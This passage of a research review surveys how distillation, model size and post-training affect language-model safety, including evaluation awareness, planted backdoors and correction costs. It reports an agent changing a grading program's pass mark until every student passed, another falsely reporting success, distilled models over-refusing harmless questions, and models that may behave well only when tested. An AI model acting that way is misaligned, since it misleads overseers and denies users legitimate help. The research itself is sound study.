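The results varied widely between training runs. In the first test, the three runs behind the 35.5% average gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. Qwen students of a Llama teacher averaged 25.5%, against 16.2% for the original Qwen model, but one of the three runs was well below the original. Dang and colleagues also tested Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, each taught by a teacher of the same size. The increases were 29 and 16 points, compared with 34 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Runs varied too much for these three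 figures to show whether larger models are more resistant.

A second model checked the filtered plans for signs of destructive intent and removed one of 1,200, which did not reduce the transfer. The remaining plans used milder actions than the reversible teacher's, so a student that copied the visible choices should have become more careful. Dang and colleagues suggest that the filter may carry information, because it removes far more plans for some tasks than for others. But at 14 and 32 billion parameters the filter removed little and the habit still transferred, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

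When a task explicitly forbade destruction, the students broke the rule in 0% to 3% of trials in nearly every condition. They also failed to learn a version of the habit that depended on a trigger, although the teacher in that experiment had learned it only moderately well.

### A failed attempt to distil good habits

These experiments might suggest that developers can pass on good habits just as easily. In *Disposition Distillation at Small Scale*, Sadasivan (2026) tried to teach models with 0.6 to 2.3 billion parameters to check their work, admit uncertainty and respond to correction. Several larger models wrote the training examples.

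A student based on Qwen3-0.6B initially appeared to gain 15.3 points on HumanEval, a programming test, and 33.9 points on a test of handling uncertainty, but both gains disappeared when Sadasivan checked them. The programming test had cut answers off after 512 tokens. With twice that limit, the student scored 28.0%, compared with 36.0% for the original model. With the same grading instructions for both models, the student also scored slightly lower than the original on the uncertainty test.

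The student learned to write phrases such as "let me reconsider", but it became worse at correcting its answers. After being told that an answer was wrong, it found the right one 7.5% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the original model. Gemma 4 E2B, trained the same way on questions about French cooking, covered 38% of the required facts, down from 45%, although the training examples contained the correct facts. Sadasivan's explanation is that training strengthened the style most because every example had the same style but different facts.

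Sadasivan tested no larger models, so we can't tell whether these were too small. The examples were also poorly suited to some of the tests. In the programming experiments, 89% of the teachers' responses were essays instead of code. Much smaller models can take on simple traits, as the Pythia students did with 160 million parameters. Taking on a favourite animal requires only a shift in probabilities, whereas correcting a mistake also requires the ability to find the right answer.

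### Distilled reasoning models and ordinary assistants

Most of the teachers described so far had a trait that researchers gave them on purpose. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) examined released reasoning models, including DeepSeek's R1 students, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and compared them with instruction-tuned models from the same families. Lower figures in the table are better.

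| Test | Instruction-tuned | Distilled from a reasoning teacher | Fine-tuned on written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% | 41.9% |
| Toxicity score, instructions to avoid toxicity | 13.5% | 13.8% | 40.9% |
| Answers that endorse stereotypes, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% | 4.5% |
| Private details revealed, after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% | 82.7% |
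| Private details revealed, after examples of revealing them | 96.5% | 49.7% | 88.2% |

No single safety score could describe how the distilled models compared with the ordinary assistants. The distilled models were close to the assistants on toxicity, about twice as likely to endorse stereotypes and much better at protecting private details. They refused 32% of harmless questions about right and wrong, compared with 0.5% for the instruction-tuned models. On prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, the share they handled safely fell from 80% to 20%.

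The last two columns also show how much the details of training matter. DeepSeek fine-tuned its students on R1's written reasoning, so the two groups learned in broadly similar ways. Yet when the prompt gave examples of refusing, one group revealed private details 16 times as often as the other. The groups differed in their training text, base models and teachers, and Kini and colleagues did not separate these causes.

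The comparison also does not show that the stereotyping came from R1, because it is between the students and ordinary assistants, not their teacher. DeepSeek built at least one of its students on a base model without instruction tuning. If the smaller students started the same way, their weaknesses may come from a lack of safety training as well as from anything they took from R1.

### Teacher, base model or later training

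Developers often continue training a student after distillation, which could in principle undo what it learned from its teacher. Tang and Yen tested this on their Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students. One method was preference training, in which a model learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers. The other was fine-tuning on examples from the same safety dataset. The figures are for harm avoidance.

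| Student | Teacher | No further training | After preference training | After safety fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Unmodified | 45.6% | 52.1% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Harm-accepting | 31.0% | 39.3% | 3.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Unmodified | 44.7% | 72.5% | 7.6% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Harm-accepting | 28.1% | 65.5% | 4.1% |

In Granite, preference training changed harm avoidance more than the choice of teacher had, and it narrowed the gap between the two students from 16.6 points to 7.0. In Qwen2.5-7B, the gap shrank only from 14.6 points to 12.8. Fine-tuning removed most of the gap by making every student far worse at avoiding harm, and all four then complied with at least 60% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. Later training can therefore outweigh the teacher's influence, but the name of the training method isn't enough to predict whether harm avoidance will improve or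 worsen.

More careful repairs are possible on a small scale. In *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026) adjusted distilled models with 120 to 760 million parameters while limiting how far their predictions could change. The models' scores improved by 5% to 9% on ethical judgement and by 2% to 5% on truthfulness, while their ability to predict text fell by at most 1.6%.

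The teacher's influence is clearest in choices that no rule settles, such as whether to accept a risk to reach a goal or to delete a file that could be archived. These tendencies slightly change what the teacher writes on almost any subject, which gives a student many chances to learn them. A behaviour tied to a trigger affects less of the teacher's output, and whether it transfers depends heavily on the student's training prompts and on whether the student learns from the teacher's probabilities or only from its text.

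The student's base model affects how much of a teacher's tendency it takes on. The contrast between Qwen and Mistral teachers with the same Granite student shows that the match between teacher and student matters as well as the teacher's behaviour. Refusals of harmful requests appear to depend more on the student's starting point, including any safety training its developer had already given it. Both teachers complied with about 5% of HarmBench requests. After learning from the same two teachers, the Qwen2.5-7B students complied with about 21% and the Granite students with 7% to 9%.

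Later training had the largest effect on overall harm avoidance in these experiments. The students in the last table all have 7 or 8 billion parameters, but their results range from 3% to 73%.

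## 2025–2026: Safety trends against size are tested again

Most recent comparisons of safety and size use models that anyone can download, which differ in much more than size. Some learned from a stronger teacher model and may have taken on its tendencies, and others are mixture-of-experts models, which have two parameter counts. In 2025 and 2026, several groups plotted safety results for such mixed collections and often disagreed about whether safety improved or worsened with size. Size trends were easier to interpret when one researcher applied the same training to every size.

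### How two extra models change a trend

This example uses invented numbers. A developer has five dense models built with the same recipe, and a researcher measures how often each agrees with a false claim. The researcher then adds two models from other developers.

| Invented model | Parameters | Agrees with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1 billion | 11% |
| Dense | 2 billion | 14% |
| Dense | 4 billion | 20% |
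| Dense | 8 billion | 24% |
| Dense | 16 billion | 31% |
| Distilled | 2 billion | 40% |
| Mixture-of-experts | 64 billion total, 4 billion active | 10% |

The best straight line through the five dense models is

share (%) = 10 + 5 × log₂(N in billions)

Each doubling of size adds 5 points, so the forecast for a model with 128 billion parameters is 10 + 5 × 7 = 45%. The other two models change the line as follows.

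| Models in the fit | Change per doubling | Forecast for 128 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Five dense models | +5.0 points | 45% |
| Plus the distilled model | +3.1 points | 39% |
| Plus the mixture-of-experts model, at 64 billion | −0.6 points | 19% |
| The same seven models, with the last one at 4 billion | +2.9 points | 36% |

The distilled model learned its habit of agreeing from its teacher. Because it is small and agrees often, it flattens the trend line. The mixture-of-experts model had post-training that discouraged the habit, and the researcher measured its rate of agreement at 10%. That rate is the same whichever parameter count is used, but the choice of count changes the slope. The total count places the model far to the right of the others, where a single point strongly affects the slope, and the rise becomes a slight fall. The model has little effect when plotted by its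 active count, which places it in the middle.

The five dense models behave as they did before. If their developer trains a larger one with the same recipe, 45% is still the best forecast, and the two added models are almost irrelevant to it. If the next model is instead a mixture-of-experts model with 128 billion total and 8 billion active parameters, the last line in the table gives 36% or 25%, depending on which count the researcher uses, with little reason to trust either figure.

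### A power law for evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. It concerns safety researchers because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. If this ability grew predictably with size, developers could estimate in advance how much to trust their tests.

In September 2025, Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, reported such a trend across 15 models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters. They did not ask the models whether they were in a test. They looked for a sign of it in each model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce while processing text:

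1. They took 203 short questions about being tested and recorded the activations for a "testing" version and a "deployment" version of each. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in every layer.
2. They ran 400 other prompts through the model, half of them from tests and half from ordinary use, and scored each prompt by how far its activations pointed in that direction.
3. They calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen test prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5.

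An AUROC well below 0.5 also separates the two kinds of prompt, only in reverse. They therefore used the distance from 0.5 and kept the best layer:

awareness score = largest value of |AUROC − 0.5| over all layers

Larger models tended to score higher. Chaudhary and colleagues described the trend as a power law, without giving an exponent, and proposed using it to forecast deceptive behaviour in larger models. In a later reanalysis, the correlation between score and size was 0.60, so size accounted for about 36% of the variation.

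Their choice of models affected the result. They left out Alibaba's Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, citing reports that Qwen's training data had included some benchmarks. Those reports concerned other tests. Among the families they kept, Gemma 3 appears in five sizes and the others in only one or two. (The models they name in those families come to ten, not 15.)

Chaudhary and colleagues also plotted gpt-oss-20b at 20 billion parameters, although it uses only about 3.6 billion on each token. Using the active count would move the point left by almost a third of the graph's width, on a logarithmic axis from 0.27 to 70 billion. The model's score was also uncertain, since it was much higher with the default chat format than with two alternatives. They did say that mixture-of-experts designs make it hard to establish consistent trends across families.

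### More sizes within each family

The paper tested few models within each family. To fill that gap, Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, used much the same method on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5. Manek also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test or from real use.

| Model | Best AUROC from activations | Correct when asked directly |
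|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 50.8% |
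| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.694 | 51.5% |

In Qwen 2.5, the AUROC rises, falls and partly recovers. A researcher who had tested only the 0.5- and 14-billion-parameter models would have reported a rise, and one who had tested only the 3- and 32-billion-parameter models would have reported a fall. In Gemma 2, both measures decline steadily, and the largest model is close to guessing when asked directly. The highest AUROC of all belongs to a Llama model with a billion parameters, which did no better than chance when asked. (It gave a usable answer only 60% of the time.)

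Manek also checked whether Qwen models had memorised the test. They were no better than the other families at completing a question from its first 60%, and the test questions were not unusually predictable for any of the models. These checks cannot rule out that the models were trained on a lot of text about AI testing in general, but they weaken the case for leaving Qwen out.

The two results contradict each other less than their titles suggest, because the main analyses have no model in common. Chaudhary and colleagues used Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1, while Manek used Gemma 2 and Llama 3.2. The only family both groups tested was Qwen 2.5, which appears in an appendix to the earlier paper, and both found that its awareness does not rise steadily with size. Manek's study shows that the power law is not general, but its largest model has 32 billion parameters, so it does not show what happens at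 70 billion.

### The wording of the prompts can reverse the trend

Two months later, *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) found a problem that affects both studies. To find the direction in a model's activations, a researcher must write some prompts that suggest a test and others that suggest ordinary use, and the method gives no rule for wording them.

Noël wrote six descriptions of a test and six of ordinary use, which make 36 pairs, and put the same tasks inside each. The models were four sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. For each pair, Noël calculated the correlation between awareness score and the logarithm of size. It ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive values and 15 negative. Three of the pairs share the same description of a test, in which an oversight team monitors the model:

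| Description of ordinary use | Correlation between score and size |
|---|---|
| An agent partway through a job for a user | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | −0.02 |
| A private chat with an ordinary person | −0.82 |

Four models are very few for a correlation, so some of this spread could have been noise. To check, Noël repeatedly split the 400 scored prompts in half and fitted the slopes separately on each half. After adjusting for the smaller samples, the two sets of slopes had a correlation of 0.87, so most of the differences between pairs of descriptions are real. Six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo 2 also gave trends in both directions. In every family, most pairs (58% to 83%) gave positive trends, which is consistent with a weak tendency to rise with size. But a researcher who uses only one pair has a substantial chance of reporting a negative trend.

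The format of the 400 scored prompts is also a problem, because the test prompts are mostly multiple-choice questions and the ordinary ones are requests from real users. A simple program that only counted words told them apart almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993). A model may therefore score highly because it represents the difference between a quiz and a request, whether or not it represents being tested. Directions that Noël built from randomly swapped labels, which carry no information about testing, reached 70% to 116% of Manek's published scores for four Qwen models. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises the same concern about format in a study of Llama 3.1 8B.

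The trend that Chaudhary and colleagues reported held after one correction. A model with more layers has more chances to produce a high score by luck, but allowing for this lowered the correlation only from 0.60 to 0.56. Noël could not apply the stricter test with swapped labels to the models in that study. Two released score files also appeared to have rows and columns exchanged, and the sign of a published trend depended on how one read them.

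Larger comparisons have relied on models' outputs. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested how well 37 open models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, could identify which of 500 conversations came from tests. The AUROC rose by about 0.07 for each tenfold increase in size. Within a family, instruction tuning raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. At the same rate, matching the largest of those gains through size alone would take about 270 times as many parameters, so post-training can matter more than a large difference in size.

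Layout explained part of this ability too. Nayan and colleagues repeated the exercise with test questions and real requests, each written in both a benchmark format and a casual one. The best score fell from 0.714 to 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about the level of guessing.

The evidence is consistent with a weak average rise in evaluation awareness with model size, but it does not support forecasts based on size. Even so, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) cites the original claim that awareness grows predictably with size as a reason to expect awareness to persist, and *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (September 2026) repeats the claim.

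### Broad safety scores level off

Broader surveys of safety do not show a single trend either, which suggests that the mixed results on evaluation awareness are not just due to the unusual difficulty of measuring it. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran 46 tests on 121 models, covering harmful requests, attacks, privacy, bias, false statements, insecure code and needless refusals, and combined the results into an overall score out of 100. In Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, the gains in this score shrink as the models get larger.

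| Qwen3.5 model | Design | Overall score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | dense | 59.0 |
| 4 billion | dense | 73.4 |
| 9 billion | dense | 74.9 |
| 27 billion | dense | 76.3 |
| 35 billion total, 3 billion active | mixture-of-experts | 75.0 |
| 122 billion total, 10 billion active | mixture-of-experts | 76.1 |

The overall score rises by more than 14 points from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters, but by only 3 from 4 to 27 billion. Deniz and colleagues saw a similar levelling-off near 4 billion in the Gemma and Llama families. They suggest that models need a certain size to learn complex safety behaviour, and that post-training matters more beyond that size. The score includes tests of factual accuracy and programming, so the early gains partly reflect general ability as well as safety.

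Neither total nor active parameter count puts both sparse models in line with the dense ones. By total count, the 35-billion-parameter model should score at least as well as the dense 27B, but it scores 1.3 points lower. By active count, it should score slightly below the dense 4B, but it scores 1.6 points higher. These gaps are small, but as large as those between neighbouring dense models.

An average can also hide opposite changes in its component scores. From the 9-billion- to the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, the overall score rose by 1.4 points while the privacy score fell from 52.7 to 48.4. Across all the models, privacy scores had little relation to most other results.

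The survey includes a real case similar to the distilled model in the invented example. Deniz and colleagues compared models that share a base but learned from different teachers. They tested adversarial robustness, which is whether a model still classifies text correctly after small misleading changes. Distillation from DeepSeek's R1 lowered the score from 56.9 to 2.6. A different form of distillation lowered it only moderately in Llama 3.1 8B and raised it in Qwen 2.5 14B. A graph of robustness against parameter count would place all versions of a base model at the same size.

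The cause of the collapse is less certain. Deniz and colleagues attribute it to training only on the teacher's text, which they argue makes a student overconfident and brittle. As evidence, they show that the R1 students' activations had little in common with those of their base models. But random guessing on such classification questions should score far above 2.6, so some of the drop may come from answers in a format the scoring program did not accept.

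### Families that move in opposite directions

The direction of the trend varies between model families. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They measured how often the most successful of several attacks drew out harmful answers on each of five sets of prompts, then averaged the five results. They found no general relation between size and safety across all 32 models. Larger Gemma models were safer, but larger models were easier to attack in the gpt-oss, Qwen and Llama families and among the models distilled from R1.

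Some of these family trends, including those for Gemma and gpt-oss, rest on only two models, so another release could easily reverse them. The study's comparisons between models of the same size are more informative. Under one kind of attack on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, Llama 3.1 70B gave unsafe answers 7.9% of the time before distillation from R1 and 58.6% afterwards. Two of Alibaba's recent base models each have one version for ordinary conversation and one for long reasoning, and these versions also differed markedly in safety.

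In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) found opposite safety trends with size in two model families on the same tasks. They put models in 40 simulated workplaces where an honest agent would miss a performance target. Each scenario has two versions, one that demands the target and one that only rewards meeting it. Four other models judged whether the agent had broken ethical, legal or safety rules to meet the target. The main results cover 12 models, including two pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same family.

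| Smaller model | Larger model | Smaller model's violations | Larger model's violations | Safe only when smaller | Safe only when larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% | 36.2% | 10 of 80 runs | 4 of 80 runs |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 43.8% | 28.8% | 1 of 80 runs | 13 of 80 runs |

In one scenario, the target was a pass rate of at least 85% among students. The smaller gpt-oss model ran the grading program, got 71% and stopped. The larger one read the program's code, found that it could change the pass mark, and tried different marks until every student passed. In a medical scenario, the larger Qwen model ordered an expensive scan for a patient with severe abdominal pain and fever, even though this hurt its score for saving money. The smaller one skipped the scan and reported success. Greater ability can help an agent find a way to cheat, but it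 can also help it understand why it shouldn't.

The evidence is stronger for Qwen than for gpt-oss. If each run that changed were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least as uneven as gpt-oss's 10 to 4 would occur about 18% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Qwen's 13 to 1 about 0.2%. Both percentages are somewhat too low, because the two versions of a scenario are not independent.

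Size is also hard to define in both pairs. The larger gpt-oss model has about six times as many total parameters as the smaller one but only about 1.4 times as many active ones (5.1 billion against 3.6 billion). Qwen3.6-Max-Preview is a closed model, and Alibaba has not published its size. Anyone comparing the small and large models in a closed product line similarly knows which is larger but not by how much, or whether the developer trained them in the same way.

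Updates to one product can affect safety as much as a change in model size. On the same benchmark, the violation rate rose from 6.3% to 21.2% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, and from 40.0% to 62.8% between Grok 4.1 and Grok 4.20. Both increases were larger than the benchmark's sampling error.

### What one recipe at every size can show

A comparison of models that differ only in size can still show how size affects a behaviour, as the five dense models did in the invented example. Such models are hard to find because developers rarely release a whole family with identical training. Researchers can approximate this comparison by applying the same post-training to each pretrained model in one family.

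Canale did this with seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, after registering the method and the rule for interpreting the results in advance. The study measured how much training it takes to correct a behaviour, as well as how often the behaviour occurs. It describes the required compute, B, with a power law:

B(N) = a × N^α

If α is below 1, the compute needed for correction grows more slowly than the model. If α is above 1, correction takes up a growing share of any compute budget proportional to model size. The compute needed for one training example is proportional to N, so α equals 1 when models of every size need the same number of examples.

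Canale trained a small set of added weights on each model, with the same settings throughout, and counted the examples needed to bring each behaviour below a fixed rate. The targets were 10% for false answers on TruthfulQA, 5% for risky answers to questions on topics such as power-seeking, and 55% for agreement with the user's stated opinion, where 50% was neutral. The model's general knowledge also had to stay within 2 points of its starting level.

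Before any correction, agreement with users rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, as it had with size in Anthropic's early plots. False answers fell from 53% to 12%, the reverse of the early trend on the same questions. However, Canale did not check whether Qwen's training text contained those questions. Risky answers stayed between 37% and 48%.

The effort required for correction followed a different pattern. The intervals in the table account for the study testing several behaviours at once.

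| Behaviour | α | Interval | Compute needed by a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | 0.9 times as much |
| Risky answers | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 3.0 times as much |
| Agreement with the user | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | 7.8 times as much |

For the first two behaviours, the whole interval lies below 0.9, the limit Canale had set for concluding that correction gets relatively easier with size. For agreement with the user, the interval includes 1, so the result doesn't show whether correction gets relatively easier or harder. The original plan included only one training run for the 72-billion-parameter model, and that run needed unusually many examples. Two more runs needed far fewer and lowered α to 0.83, but the interval still included 1. A behaviour can be frequent in large models without being hard to correct. The 72-billion-parameter model agreed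 with users 96% of the time, yet the two additional runs corrected this with 128 to 256 examples.

Canale's fourth test used a planted backdoor that made a model write a hostile sentence whenever a trigger appeared. When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples were enough to remove the backdoor at all five model sizes tested, up to 14 billion parameters. Without the trigger, 4,096 examples removed it at only one size. Whether the trainer knew about the trigger mattered much more than model size.

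### Why even a clean trend can mislead

A good fit to small models can still give a poor forecast for larger ones. Canale proves this for a cost that is the sum of several power laws with different exponents. Suppose that

B = 100 × N^0.5 + N^1.5

where N is size relative to the smallest model. At N = 1, the first term accounts for nearly all of the cost, and the slope on a logarithmic graph is 0.51. At N = 100, the terms are equal and the slope is 1.0. At N = 10,000, the second term dominates and the slope is 1.49. Someone who had measured only the smallest models would conclude that correction becomes relatively cheaper with size, and would be wrong for the largest.

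Qwen 2.5 shows signs of such a curve. For risky answers, α is 0.48 when fitted over all seven sizes and 0.71 when the fit starts at 3 billion parameters. A curved fit gives a slope of about 0.99 at 72 billion parameters, with an interval from 0.63 to 1.33, so the cost may grow in proportion to model size at the top of the range.

Another weakness of the result for false answers is that larger models start closer to the 10% target, so they have less to correct. When Canale instead set the target at half of each model's own starting rate, α rose from 0.09 to 0.57 (both measured without the usual confirming check), and the interval reached 1.00. Much of the apparent advantage of large models therefore comes from their better starting point.

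A second registered study repeated two of the measurements on five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It gave an α of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky ones, and both met the same rule as before. But the result for risky answers depends on the smallest model, without which α is 0.85, with an interval from 0.52 to 1.20. Canale could not repeat the test of agreement with the user because only three of the five models passed a preliminary check of basic competence.

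Canale also reanalysed another group's experiments on Pythia, a family in which every size trained on the same 300 billion tokens. The experiments trained classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters to resist attacks. On a spam-detection task, the compute needed to bring the attack success rate below 10% grew as N^0.60 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.78). As a share of pretraining compute, this fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The recipe was not quite constant, because the small models went through up to 60 rounds of training and the largest only five. Among the four sizes with the same number of rounds, the exponent α was 0.25, with an interval from −0.37 to 0.87. No model reached the target after training against a weaker attack, so the exponent depends on the method of correction as well as on the behaviour.

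The Qwen experiments also have limits. The models chose between two answers instead of writing freely, and the 2,000 test items on agreement came from only 55 distinct questions. Even within Qwen 2.5, the models differ in shape and pretraining settings as well as size. Canale trained only dense models, so a researcher adding the largest open models to the same trend line would again have to choose between their total and active parameter counts.

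## 2026: What can replace parameter count

By 2026, researchers plotting safety trends had four main alternatives to parameter count for the horizontal axis: the compute spent on training, the loss after pretraining, a capability score drawn from many benchmarks, and the length of task a model can complete. All four handle overtraining and mixture-of-experts models better than parameter count does, but none of them shows which teacher a distilled model learned from.

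### Training compute

The usual estimate is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) also give a formula based on chip time:

compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved

One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips to train. If each chip ran at half its peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the training took about 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%.

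Training compute distinguishes LLaMA 7B from Llama 3 8B, which has nearly the same number of parameters but took 17 times as much compute to train. It also gives a mixture-of-experts model a single measure of size, because only the parameters active for each token add to the compute.

However, some developers get more capable models than others from the same amount of compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that general ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute within a model family (R² above 0.9), but that each family has its own line. Plotting ability against compute across many families therefore mixes the effect of compute with differences between training recipes.

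### Pretraining loss

Loss measures what pretraining achieved, so it reflects the extra tokens of an overtrained model and avoids the choice between total and active parameters. But losses per token are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text and split it into the same tokens. Suppose that model A uses 1.4 tokens per word and has a loss of 2.0 nats per token, while model B uses 1.2 tokens per word and has a loss of 2.2. Model B has the higher loss per token but the lower loss per word, 2.64 nats compared with 2.80 for model A. Converting to loss per word or per character corrects for the difference in tokens, though a model still has an advantage on text that resembles its training data. Outsiders cannot measure the loss of many closed models because the companies do not release token probabilities.

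Loss is also an incomplete guide to ability. Nakamura and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models with the same training loss differed in mathematical ability, depending on how many experts they used per token. Pretraining loss also doesn't reflect changes made to a model after pretraining. The versions of Qwen2.5-32B that differ widely in competition mathematics have the same pretraining loss because they share one pretrained model.

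### Capability scores from many benchmarks

Another approach is to replace parameter count with a direct measure of ability. Ruan and colleagues collected the scores of 77 pretrained models from 21 families on eight benchmarks. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. That combination, roughly a weighted average of all eight, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models. Two more combinations, which emphasised reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

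In simplified form, with one capability score S, their method rests on two relationships:

S ≈ θ × log(C) + ν

log[P / (1 − P)] ≈ β × S + α

C is training compute and P is performance on some harder task, expressed as a fraction between 0 and 1. The constants θ and ν vary by family because some families turn compute into ability more efficiently than others. The constants β and α are the same for every family, so models with very different recipes can fall on one line when plotted against capability. To test the relationship, Ruan and colleagues fitted it to models weaker than GPT-3.5 and accurately predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

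A score like this accounts well for overtraining. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) calculated one for chat models from 12 benchmarks. Llama-3 8B Instruct scored 1.10, above Falcon 40B Instruct at 0.54 and Llama-2 7B Chat at −1.86. The mixture-of-experts model Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, slightly above the dense Llama-3 70B at 4.58.

Principal component analysis needs a nearly complete table of results, but developers test their models on different benchmarks and drop old ones that have become too easy. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, presents a method for joining such partial results into one scale. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, B's results link A to C. Epoch AI uses the method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which estimates the ability of models and the difficulty of benchmarks together,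 using item-response theory. A common form of that theory is

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp[−a × (ability − difficulty)])

where a is how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With a = 1, a model one unit above a benchmark's difficulty should score 73%, and a model one unit below it 27%. The scale has no natural zero, so Epoch AI fixed two points on it. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluations, these are Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A score of 150 therefore doesn't mean 15% more ability than 130. The method uses no release dates or compute figures, yet its estimates of ability rise steadily over time, which suggests that it measures something real.

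Any single score depends on the choice of benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B beats a much larger predecessor at programming but trails it in factual knowledge, so either model could rank higher on an index, depending on how much weight each subject gets. A high score may also overstate a model's usefulness at work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do. Even the two models that lead the index fell short of what Epoch AI expects of an employee.

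### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures ability in units of human working time. Fox, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, describes three steps. Researchers record how long skilled people take to complete each task, estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and find the length at which that chance is 50%. This length is the time horizon, h. The fitted curve has the form

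chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs and b sets how steeply the curve falls. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 3-hour task and a 20% chance on a 48-hour one.

METR (2026) found that the horizon of the best models doubled about every 7 months between 2019 and 2025. On November 20, 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, and that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Horizons that double every 3.6 months grow tenfold in a year, compared with little more than threefold if they double every 7 months.

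We know how fast time horizons are growing more precisely than we know the horizon of any one model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. But a consistent error in those times, as large as the usual difference between people, would multiply or divide each horizon by 2.3. The newest models' horizons are also hard to estimate because very long tasks are scarce. In March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

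Equal steps on the time-horizon axis may not be equal gains in ability either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This alone could cause a bend in a safety trend plotted against time horizon.

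Most of METR's tasks also have answers that a program can check. The November update added some that depend on judgement, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's staff found none of them useful, though Claude Opus 5.5 came close. Faisal also reports that the author Ramez Naam used internal data from Google and OpenAI to calculate the length of real work that models could handle at an 80% success rate. The results were about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gave about 5 and 11 hours, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

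For most safety trends, the biggest drawback is that too few of the models have been measured. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers leading public models, but not all of them. The studies of evaluation awareness and of how hard it is to correct a behaviour mostly used models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. A researcher would have to measure these models separately, and the smallest might fail nearly every task, which would give them similar scores near the bottom of the scale.

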